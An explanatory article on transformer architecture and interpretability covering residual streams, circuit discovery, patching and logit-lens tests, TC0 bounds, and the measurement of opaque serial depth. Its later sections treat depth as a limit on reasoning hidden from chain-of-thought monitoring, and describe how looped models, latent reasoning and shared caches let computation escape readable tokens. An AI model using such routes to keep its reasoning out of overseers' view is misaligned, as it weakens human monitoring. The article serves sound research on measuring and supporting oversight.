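# Circuit depth and layer count in transformers

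## Layers, the residual stream and circuits

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It predicts the next piece of text by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which share one design but differ in their learned numbers, called weights. The layer count, written L, is 12 in GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments), 96 in GPT-3 and 126 in Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. A circuit is an account of which parts of a model produced a particular behaviour and how those parts are connected. Whether a circuit's steps line up with the layers, with the first step in the first layer, the second in the second, and so on, depends on how the layers connect to one another and on what counts as a step.

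### From text to prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layers then modify the vector at every token position, and an unembedding matrix converts the result into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The computation from embedding to logits is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token. To produce longer text, the software appends that token to the input and runs the model again.

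Within a forward pass, information moves only up the stack of layers. It can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds its analysis on this point. When a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer (a chain of thought), the top layer's output at one token is passed, as a written token, to the bottom layer at the next. A model that reasons at length this way can take far more steps than it has layers, so the puzzle about steps and layers concerns a single forward pass.

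Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. A head moves information between token positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write its output at position i as

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position j, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices that determine what the head picks up and what it puts down, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The head computes these shares from the vectors themselves, and it can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. Heads in the same layer all start from the same vectors, so none of them can use what another has just found.

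The second sublayer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplying by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as entries in the vector.

### The residual stream

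Neither sublayer replaces the vector it works on. Each adds something to it. Let $x_{l-1}$ be the vector that enters layer l at some position, $a_l$ the combined output of that layer's heads and $m_l$ the output of its MLP. Then

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

In the usual design, the MLP receives $x_{l-1} + a_l$, the vector with the attention output already added, so each layer contains two stages in sequence. In some models, such as the Pythia family of open research models, both sublayers start from $x_{l-1}$ (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*), so the attention output can't reach an MLP until the next layer. Two models with the same layer count can therefore differ in how many stages they run in sequence.

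Applying the equation repeatedly from the bottom of the stack gives

$$x_l = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding. The vector at any height is the input plus the sum of all updates so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and say that sublayers "read" from it and "write" to it. Reading means multiplying by a matrix; writing means adding.

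Take layer 20 of some model. Its heads read $x_{19}$, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up:

$$W x_{19} = W x_0 + W a_1 + W m_1 + \dots + W a_{19} + W m_{19}$$

One of those terms is $W m_3$, the output of the MLP in layer 3. Layers 4 to 19 add their own terms but leave this one unchanged, so layer 20 can read layer 3's output as directly as layer 19's. Elhage and colleagues use the term "virtual weights" for the product of one layer's writing matrix and a later layer's reading matrix, which gives the effective connection between the two layers, however many lie in between. (Real models also rescale the vector before each read. The rescaling depends on the whole sum, but it multiplies every term by the same factor, so the argument still holds.) The embedding also connects directly to the unembedding without passing through any layer, and this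 path can encode facts such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The residual stream makes a direct connection between two layers possible, but a given model may not use it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase earlier information by writing its negative. Layer 3's output may therefore be gone by layer 20, or too faint to matter. Finding which connections carry a behaviour requires examining the trained model as well as its architecture.

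### Features, circuits and the choice of node

The idea of a circuit comes from work on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied a vision network called InceptionV1 and proposed that its basic units are features. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) that stands for a recognisable concept, such as a curve or a dog's head. The direction can be a single neuron, but often is not. One neuron in InceptionV1, for instance, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Features joined by weights form a circuit, such as one that detects cars by combining features for windows and wheels.

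In the network as Olah and colleagues describe it, every neuron takes its input from the layer just below, so a chain of three features spans three layers almost by definition. Transformer research also uses the word "circuit", but a transformer's layers are connected differently. In a transformer, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are parts of the model, and an edge runs from one node to a later one when the second reads something the first wrote to the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that edges can join layers that are not neighbours, because outputs are added together in the residual stream.

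Researchers have used whole layers, single attention heads and MLPs, individual neurons, and features as the nodes of a circuit graph, and the choice greatly changes the graph's size. GPT-2 small has 12 nodes if the nodes are layers, and 156 if they are heads and MLPs (12 layers of 12 heads, plus 12 MLPs). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the second count. The somewhat larger models that Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLPs, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives this as the reason most automated searches stay with heads and MLPs.

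The choice of nodes also changes how many steps a circuit has. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up two-step circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The circuit would still work if the neuron were in the first layer's MLP, because the MLP reads after attention has written. It would then still have two steps if heads and neurons are the nodes, but only one if layers are.

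Learned features can also reduce the number of steps in a circuit. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) analysed an 18-layer model using a transcoder, a sparse substitute trained to imitate the MLPs. Each feature in their version reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They chose this design partly because it makes circuits much simpler. A concept that several layers build up together can then appear as one node, and so count as one step.

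Experiments suggest that none of these choices is simply the right one. Li and Subramani took the top-scoring 10% of nodes as the circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of those circuits. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an individual example's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. The head and MLP circuits were stable across examples but hardly specific to their task, since disabling one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as its own. The neuron circuits were specific but varied between examples. These figures come from one scoring method, and a second method, applied to the same tasks and the same heads and MLPs, selected largely different circuits. The number of steps in a task's circuit therefore depends on the choice of nodes and the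 method used to find the circuit.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires, uses "circuit" in a different sense. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates joined by wires, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt this idea, using gates that add and multiply numbers, to measure how much a neural network must do in sequence. They prefer this to counting layers because it is unclear whether a rescaling operation counts as a layer, or whether attention should count for more than a single matrix multiplication. Their measure is the depth of the shallowest circuit, within a size limit, that computes the same function as the model. That circuit need not resemble the model's own parts, whereas a circuit in interpretability is a claim about what one trained model does inside.

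### Three ways to test a circuit

Ablation disables a part of the model and measures how the output changes. The crudest form sets the part's output to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead replaced it with its average over similar sentences, because later parts may rely on that average being present. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Near the top of the stack, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Ablating all of these at once reduced the model's preference for Mary over John by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this work took over. Ablating any single MLP, apart from the first layer's, also left performance good, but ablating all the later ones together destroyed it, so a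 layer that a model can lose without harm may still be one that it normally uses.

Activation patching is more targeted. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a slightly different target prompt and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated this on Llama-3.1-70B with one prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is and another about where the Colosseum is. They replaced the residual stream vector after layer 20 at the last token of "Colosseum" with the vector from the same layer at the token "Tower". The model's answer for the Colosseum changed from Rome to Paris.

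That one vector was therefore enough to carry the landmark's identity. But the vector is a sum containing the output of every layer up to that point, so this does not show that layer 20 worked anything out. Heimersheim and Nanda stress a related asymmetry. Copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the working one shows which are necessary to maintain it. In their Nobel example, the first test finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output alone leaves "Peace" corrupted. The second also finds the head, so an experimenter who ran only the first would count one step instead of two.

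The third test, the logit lens, reads the residual stream without changing it. It applies the unembedding matrix, normally used after the last layer, to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens. It comes from nostalgebraist's post *interpreting GPT* (2020), which found that GPT-2's intermediate vectors often decode to rough guesses that later layers refine. Applied to the vector that Lincroft and colleagues patched, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This ranking would suggest that the vector mostly represents France, yet patching it in was enough to make the model answer "Paris".

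The logit lens can also miss information that is present. In nostalgebraist's own test, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The lens ranked the word first only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried it in some form all along. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the paper's trained replacement did. The layer at which a concept becomes readable is therefore weak evidence about which layer computed it.

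### Two steps in three layers

Suppose a three-layer model must work out from "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C" who A's grandchild is. This takes two steps, or hops, from A to B and then from B to C. The hops might happen in layers 1 and 2, leaving little for layer 3 to compute. They might happen in layers 1 and 3, with B kept in the residual stream while layer 2 computes something else. Or all three layers might contribute a little to both hops. The architecture constrains only their order. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) explains that if the model has to look up both facts in its weights, the first must be stored in an earlier layer than the second. It also reports that the model failed to combine the facts even when they had been trained into the correct order of layers.

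In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on prompts containing five shuffled two-hop chains of symbols. Each chain leads from A to C through two pairs, A–B and B–C. Skipping every MLP barely changed the model's accuracy, so the attention heads performed the reasoning. In layer 1, the head copies the first symbol of each pair into the position of the second, so B's position also holds A, and C's position also holds B. In layer 2, the final token, which is the query for A, attends to B's position because it holds A, and copies B. In layer 3, it uses B to attend to C's position, which holds B, and copies C.

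Even in a circuit this neat, hops and layers do not match one to one. The first layer performs no hop but prepares for both. Layer 3 needs both B from layer 2 and the copy that layer 1 left at C's position, so the circuit is not a simple chain. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens to study a different trained model on a two-hop task. Evidence for the intermediate answer built up gradually until layer 5, and evidence for the final answer rose in the layers after it, so each hop appeared to occupy a range of layers.

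"Depth" can refer to any of five quantities in such a case:

- Layer count is the number of layers the architecture has, L.
- Serial depth is the length of the longest unavoidable chain of elementary operations, with unlimited parallel work allowed.
- Path length is the number of links from input to output along a route through a circuit.
- The number of hops is the number of logical steps in the task.
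- Effective depth is the number of layers whose work depends on the results of earlier layers.

In Guo and colleagues' three-layer network, the number of hops is two. The route through all three heads has four links, including those from the embedding and to the output, while the route that skips layer 2 has three. Serial depth is measured in single additions and multiplications. However, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a version of it correlates strongly with layer count across open-weight models.

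## How many sequential operations a stack of layers allows

Of the five kinds of depth, serial depth is the most closely tied to layer count. A layer can't start until the layer below it has finished, so each extra layer lengthens the chain of operations that must happen in order. Widening a layer mostly adds operations that can run in parallel. Complexity theorists have used this to prove limits on what a single forward pass can compute, and other researchers have counted the operations in particular models.

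### Fixed depth and the class TC0

A Boolean circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task defined for inputs of any length n, such as deciding whether most of n bits are ones, needs a family of circuits, one for each n. The task belongs to the class TC0 if some family solves it with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. TC0 problems are, roughly, those that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds.

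Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers lies in TC0, provided that the vector at each position fits into a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. Their proof builds the Boolean circuit layer by layer, mainly using lookup tables. A function of c log n bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3 can compute it, with NOT gates at the bottom, one AND gate for each possible input in the middle, and OR gates at the top.

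Each layer needs three such tables in sequence. The first compares two positions, the second multiplies a vector by its share of attention, and the third does everything that happens after attention, including the whole MLP. Attention also requires two sums over all n positions, one to turn the comparisons into shares and one to mix the vectors. Circuits with majority gates can compute such a sum, to the required precision, in some constant depth s. With another 3 for the embedding, the total for L layers is

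$$\text{depth} = 3 + (9 + 2s)L$$

Every layer adds the same amount to the depth of the Boolean circuit, so circuit depth grows linearly with layer count. In the proof, this amount depends little on a layer's inner workings, because a complicated MLP and a trivial one both become a table of depth 3.

Lowering the assumed precision affects the result more than raising it does. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a transformer whose numbers have a constant number of bits falls into a weaker class, AC0, which lacks majority gates and can't decide whether most of n bits are ones. Real models use a constant number of bits, typically 16 or 32. Merrill and Sabharwal chose log n bits because that is enough for one position to point to another but too few to pack the entire input into one vector, which resembles a real model with a long input.

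Transformers of constant depth stay within TC0 even with greater precision or greater width. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that the limit still holds when the number of bits grows as a power of the input length n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that it also holds when the width grows as a power of n.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem places a forward pass inside TC0, so a forward pass cannot solve problems outside that class. Merrill and Sabharwal list several candidates, including solving systems of linear equations and checking whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given string. These are among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If one of them were in TC0, all of P would be. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than P, but nobody had proved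 it when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in August 2026, so these exclusions are conditional.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) gives a simple example of a problem that seems to require many sequential steps. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and eight short rules determine its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. No known general method for finding a cell's state N steps later does much better than computing the steps in order. A model with a fixed number of layers would therefore have too few layers once N was large enough.

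The theorem covers only a single pass, so writing out intermediate steps can remove the restriction. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P if it may write a number of tokens that grows as a power of n before it answers. If the number of tokens grows only as log n, the model remains within TC0.

Even for a single pass, the theorem covers only behaviour as n grows without limit, and only exact answers on every input. It therefore puts a model with 2 layers in the same class as one with 200, and either may solve a problem on short inputs that the theorem rules out in general. Liu and colleagues also note that a parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

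Experiments can measure the limit for a particular task. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 such rearrangements, into a single rearrangement. During training, the models received the correct running result at every position. Models with 2 layers got the result right up to about position 8, however long the input was. Models with 4 layers got it right up to about position 30, and models with 8 layers up to about position 110.

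Layer count limited how many steps of the task a model could complete, and adding layers raised the limit. But a model could complete more steps than it had layers, because some algorithms perform many steps in few layers. The 8-layer model completed about 14 steps per layer.

### Counting operations one by one

TC0 can't distinguish a 20-layer model from a 40-layer one, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to give each model a number, which they call its opaque serial depth. They start by fixing what counts as one operation. It is either a combination of two numbers (by addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum) or a function of a single number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding up n numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ operations in sequence, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. (The brackets mean rounding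 up.)

With operations defined this way, the depth of the shallowest equivalent circuit is

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes with weights θ, C is any circuit that computes it, and P is a path through C. The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit, C could be a huge lookup table of every possible input, and any network would count as shallow.

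Each token a model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a long answer is the output of one large circuit containing many copies of the network. In the final step of the definition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark the points in this circuit where a person could read what is being passed on, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between marked points, and it is called "opaque" because it counts only the computation between readable points. In an ordinary transformer, it is the depth of one forward pass at the longest context the model accepts, because the sums over positions are longest there.

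They illustrate the count with a small MLP that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 operation) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1), adds them up in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), which makes 3.

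The total is 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight neurons would add 2, one for each sum, while another hidden layer of four neurons would add 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The smallest model has 1 billion parameters, 26 layers and a width of 1,152 (the number of entries in the residual stream vector). In 22 of the layers, attention covers at most the last 512 tokens. Each of these layers takes 169 operations: 71 for attention, 28 for the MLP, 68 for four rescaling steps and 2 for adding the results to the residual stream. The other four layers attend to the full context of 32,768 tokens, so they take 181 operations each. Embedding and output add 48.

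| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Width | Upper bound on serial depth | Bound per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 173 |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 183 |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 182 |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 188 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and most of that increase comes from having 2.4 times as many layers.

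All these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is intractable in general, so the researchers constructed one that works and measured its depth. A shallower one may exist, and they give no lower bounds. The figures also depend on how carefully someone looks for ways to reduce depth. Their automatic calculator gives 5,728 for the 1B model, 28% more than the hand count, partly because it treats some additions as separate steps when they could be part of a larger sum.

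### Layers against width

The variant that correlates so strongly with layer count across open-weight models comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published it in 2026. For a standard transformer, it comes to roughly

$$L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where d is the width and S the number of tokens in the context. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer. Four of these run over the width or a small multiple of it: those that prepare the attention heads' inputs, combine the heads' outputs, and perform the MLP's two matrix multiplications. Another sum runs over the tokens in the context. The 17 covers everything else, including a sum over the entries of a single head, which the formula assumes to number about 128.

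For a model with 20 layers, a width of 2,048 and a context of 8,192 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 11 and 13. Each layer then contributes 44 + 13 + 17 = 74, and the total is 1,480. Doubling the number of layers doubles the total to 2,960. Doubling the width to 4,096 raises it only to 1,560, an increase of about 5%, and doubling the context raises it to 1,500. Matching 20 extra layers by width alone would require a width of more than 500 million.

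Developers have mostly added layers more slowly than parameters. Redwood Research found that among open models, depth grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so doubling the depth goes with using about 16 times as many parameters per token. None of the open models that reason in written text had a depth above 17,000.

For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research arrives at 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 in the earlier count. The model is the same, but the unit is different. In this variant, one operation can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, however complicated, as long as the circuit has no more than $10^{26}$ gates. This allows three kinds of saving:

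- Gemma's activations take up 16 bits each, so two fit into one value, and the first operation in a sum can combine four numbers instead of two.
- A single operation can multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and apply ReLU, which would take three operations in sequence under the earlier rules.
- The circuit can work out the factor for a rescaling step while the next matrix multiplication is already under way, and apply it afterwards.

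With all three, a layer with the 512-token window takes 73 operations instead of 169. The saving on rescaling could also have been made under the earlier rules, so part of the gap reflects a more thorough search for a shallow circuit. Any circuit allowed under the earlier rules is also allowed under the newer ones, as long as the model's numbers have no more than 32 bits. The earlier figure of 4,490 is therefore consistent with the newer one, but is a looser bound on the newer quantity. Depth figures for two models are comparable only if both were counted in the same way and with the same effort. For models with secret architectures, Redwood Research recommends reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's.

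### Architectures that break the link

Layer count is a proxy for serial depth because information in an ordinary transformer passes through each layer once before the model outputs a token. Several newer designs change this.

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. Running the whole stack k times multiplies its serial depth by k. A 60-layer model that runs its stack twice has the same serial depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, although it stores the weights of only 60 layers. The relevant layer count is therefore the number of layers the model applies, including repeats, which the stored weights alone don't show.

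Redwood Research mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be looped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the model's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, any looping has added much less depth than the architecture allows.

Latent reasoning allows even greater depth. In a design called COCONUT, the model feeds the vector from its top layer directly back in at the bottom instead of converting it into a token first. Because no readable text interrupts the chain, the depths of successive passes add up. The 20-layer model from the example above would have a depth of 1,480 in ordinary use and about 1.5 million after 1,000 latent steps. Redwood Research treats a model the same way if it reasons in newly invented tokens that had no meaning when it learned to predict text. Redwood still counts a written chain of thought as a break even if it has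 become garbled during training, a deliberate simplification that makes it possible to work out the depth before training begins.

The theorem about TC0 applies differently to these designs. He and colleagues note that a model with a fixed number of loops or latent steps stays in TC0, since a constant multiple of a constant depth is still constant. The model can leave TC0 only if the number of steps grows with the input. They also consider filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols that a model can process before it answers. These add width but no depth, because the model works on the extra positions in parallel.

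Sharing a cache between loops can also create long chains of sequential operations. When a transformer generates text, it stores some of what each layer computed at earlier tokens, and attention at the same layer reads it back. Suppose a looped model runs ten loops per token but saves memory by keeping only five slots, so that the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. At the next token, the first loop reads what the previous token's sixth loop stored. This moves information from a later loop to an earlier one without turning it into text, and it can happen again at every token that follows. The longest chain therefore grows with the length of the text even though each token gets only ten loops, so a limit on loops per token would not limit the model's serial depth.

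A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts run in parallel, so they add parameters without adding much depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gives a depth of 4,096 for such a model with 91 billion parameters, of which it uses 11 billion per token. For Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number per token, it gives 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. However, their example has 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and a context of only 512 tokens, so much of the difference has other causes. Experts mainly break the connection between depth and the total number of parameters, leaving the connection between depth and the number of layers intact.

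Two models in Redwood Research's comparison have far more depth per layer than the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each layer runs two repetitive normalisation procedures that add 100 operations each, for a total of 12,200. Each procedure works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so hardly any reasoning can happen in it. Redwood Research therefore regards the high figure as a flaw in its own definition of depth.

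The other outlier, Kimi-K3, is harder to dismiss. Some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running state updated at each token. Performing these updates one after another would make depth grow in proportion to the length of the text, but an equivalent parallel calculation is only moderately deeper than ordinary attention. Redwood Research considers the resulting increase somewhat concerning for monitoring the model's reasoning, but probably less so than the same depth reached by stacking more layers.

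### A ceiling on sequential work

Even a careful count of serial depth gives only an upper bound on the sequential operations a model uses. A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so Gemma 3 1B has the same bound of 4,490 when it completes "Barack" with "Obama" as when it has to combine several facts, although the direct path from embedding to output may be enough for "Obama". Operations also don't convert into reasoning hops at a fixed rate. Most of those counted are stages of long sums, and adding up 1,152 products takes 11 operations without completing anything a person would call a step of reasoning.

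Training can also change how much of the available depth a model uses. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to do in a single pass several steps that it used to write out. The model then does more sequential work within the pass, but its architecture, and therefore its serial depth, stays the same. There is also evidence that some trained models barely use some of their layers.

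In a second experiment, He and colleagues described the task of combining rearrangements in ordinary language and gave it to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, which have 4 to 32 billion parameters and dozens of layers. With a full written chain of thought, the largest model solved 62% of problems with four rearrangements. Without one, no model got more than 3% right at any length from 4 to 16, and guessing would get 1.7% right. Yet the 2-layer networks in the first experiment could handle about eight rearrangements in a single pass. The comparison is uneven because those networks had learned the rules for combining rearrangements during training, while the Qwen3 models had to read them from the prompt. Even so, a lack of layers probably doesn't explain why the Qwen3 models failed on sequences of four without a chain of thought.

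## Paths that skip layers, and circuits made of attention heads

Serial depth depends on the longest chain of operations in a forward pass, but most routes from input to output are shorter because the residual stream lets information skip layers. A path is defined by which layers it passes through and which it skips. The simplest measure of its length is the number of layers it passes through, which is one less than the number of links from input to output.

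### Counting paths

A path can go through each layer or skip it, so a model with L layers has $2^L$ paths. A 20-layer model has 1,048,576. One of them goes straight from the embedding to the output, 20 pass through a single layer, 184,756 pass through ten, and one passes through all 20. The average length is 10. If every path mattered equally, a typical path would use half the layers, and doubling the layer count would double its length.

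Long paths may matter less than short ones, however. Suppose that going round a layer leaves a signal unchanged, while passing through the layer multiplies it by a strength r. A path of length k then has weight $r^k$, and the mean length, weighted in this way, is

$$\bar{k} = \frac{\sum_k k \binom{L}{k} r^k}{\sum_k \binom{L}{k} r^k} = \frac{Lr}{1+r}$$

| Layers (L) | Strength per layer (r) | Mean path length |
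|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

With 20 layers and a strength of 0.2, paths of length 10 make up 18% of all paths but carry only 0.05% of the weight. Paths of length 1 to 6 carry 94% of the weight. Doubling the layer count doubles the mean length if each layer stays as strong, but hardly changes it if each layer is half as strong.

This formula is a linear idealisation, and the values of r are illustrations, not measurements. Real layers differ in strength, and their contributions can cancel out. They are also nonlinear, which causes a deeper problem. For two layers $f_1$ and $f_2$, the output is

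$$x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\big)$$

If $f_2$ were linear, the last term would split into $f_2(x_0)$, for the path that skips layer 1, and $f_2(f_1(x_0))$, for the path through both layers. Suppose instead that $f_2$ subtracts 1.5 from its input and replaces any negative result with zero. If $x_0$ and $f_1(x_0)$ are both 1, their sum is 2 and $f_2$ outputs 0.5. Given either one alone, it would output 0, so the 0.5 can't be attributed to either path by itself. In a real network, the count still shows which routes exist, but how much one path contributes depends on what arrives through the others.

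### Short paths in image networks

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) uses this way of counting to study residual networks, which are image classifiers whose layers add to a running sum, as a transformer's do. Its main example has 110 layers grouped into 54 modules. Each module has a bypass, so there are $2^{54}$ paths.

They first deleted single modules from the trained network, leaving the bypasses in place. Most deletions made no noticeable difference. Deleting modules that reduce the image's resolution did the most harm, but even that was modest. They then tried the same on a 15-layer version of VGG, an older design with no bypasses. Deleting any one layer reduced its accuracy to chance. VGG has only one path, so any deletion breaks it. Deleting a module from the residual network closes only half of its paths. Deleting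 ten modules leaves one path in 1,024, yet the error rate was still only around 20%. Performance collapsed when they deleted 20 modules.

Deletions mostly remove long paths, because a long path is more likely to include a deleted module. By Veit and colleagues' formula, the share of paths of length k that survive ten deletions is $\binom{44}{k} / \binom{54}{k}$. That is 34% for paths of length 5, but 0.035% for paths of length 27, the average length in this network. If the network relies mostly on short paths, we should expect it to be resilient to deletions.

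To find out which paths matter in training, they measured the gradient, the signal that travels backward through a network and determines how each weight should change. Along randomly chosen paths, it shrank roughly exponentially with path length. Accounting for the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths. More than 95% of paths have 19 to 35 modules. In the idealised formula, a mean length of 11 out of 54 modules would correspond to r of about 0.26.

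As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at a time, so the average path had 11.5 modules. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version had an error rate of 7.37%, so extra width could replace most of the depth but not all of it. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) found that most of the paths that matter early in training are shorter than half the network's depth, and that longer paths matter more as training continues.

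All of this concerns image classifiers. Also, a network may normally use a module even if it can work without it, as with GPT-2 small's name movers. Researchers have since applied the deletion test to language models, but circuits made of attention heads give more direct evidence about which paths a transformer uses.

### Virtual weights between heads

A path through two heads matters only if the second head reads what the first one wrote. The virtual weights between them measure how much it reads. For example, if the residual stream had only two entries and a head in layer 3 wrote along (1, 0), a head in layer 20 that reads along (0.6, 0.8) would pick up 0.6 of that signal, while one that reads along (0, 1) would pick up nothing.

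Elhage and colleagues point out that a head typically reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much wider residual stream. Two heads can therefore easily have no effect on each other, and many of the counted paths may carry almost no information.

A head has three reading matrices. With $W_Q$ it computes a query from the current position, and with $W_K$ it computes a key from each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets. With $W_V$ it computes the value, the information it copies from there. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one in three ways:

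- In Q-composition, it changes the query, and so what the later head matches on.
- In K-composition, it changes the keys, and so which positions match.
- In V-composition, it changes the values, and so what the later head copies.

Only V-composition passes the same information through both heads. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a "virtual attention head" because it behaves like one head with its own attention pattern. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so virtual heads could in principle do a great deal.

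To see how much they do in practice, the researchers devised an ablation that limits the length of paths. They applied it to a two-layer transformer without MLPs:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded every head's attention pattern. All later runs used these recorded patterns.
2. They ran it again, saving each head's output but keeping it out of the residual stream. Only the direct path from embedding to unembedding reached the logits.
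3. They ran it a third time and added the saved outputs to the stream. Each head had computed its output from the embedding alone, so the logits now reflected paths through at most one head.

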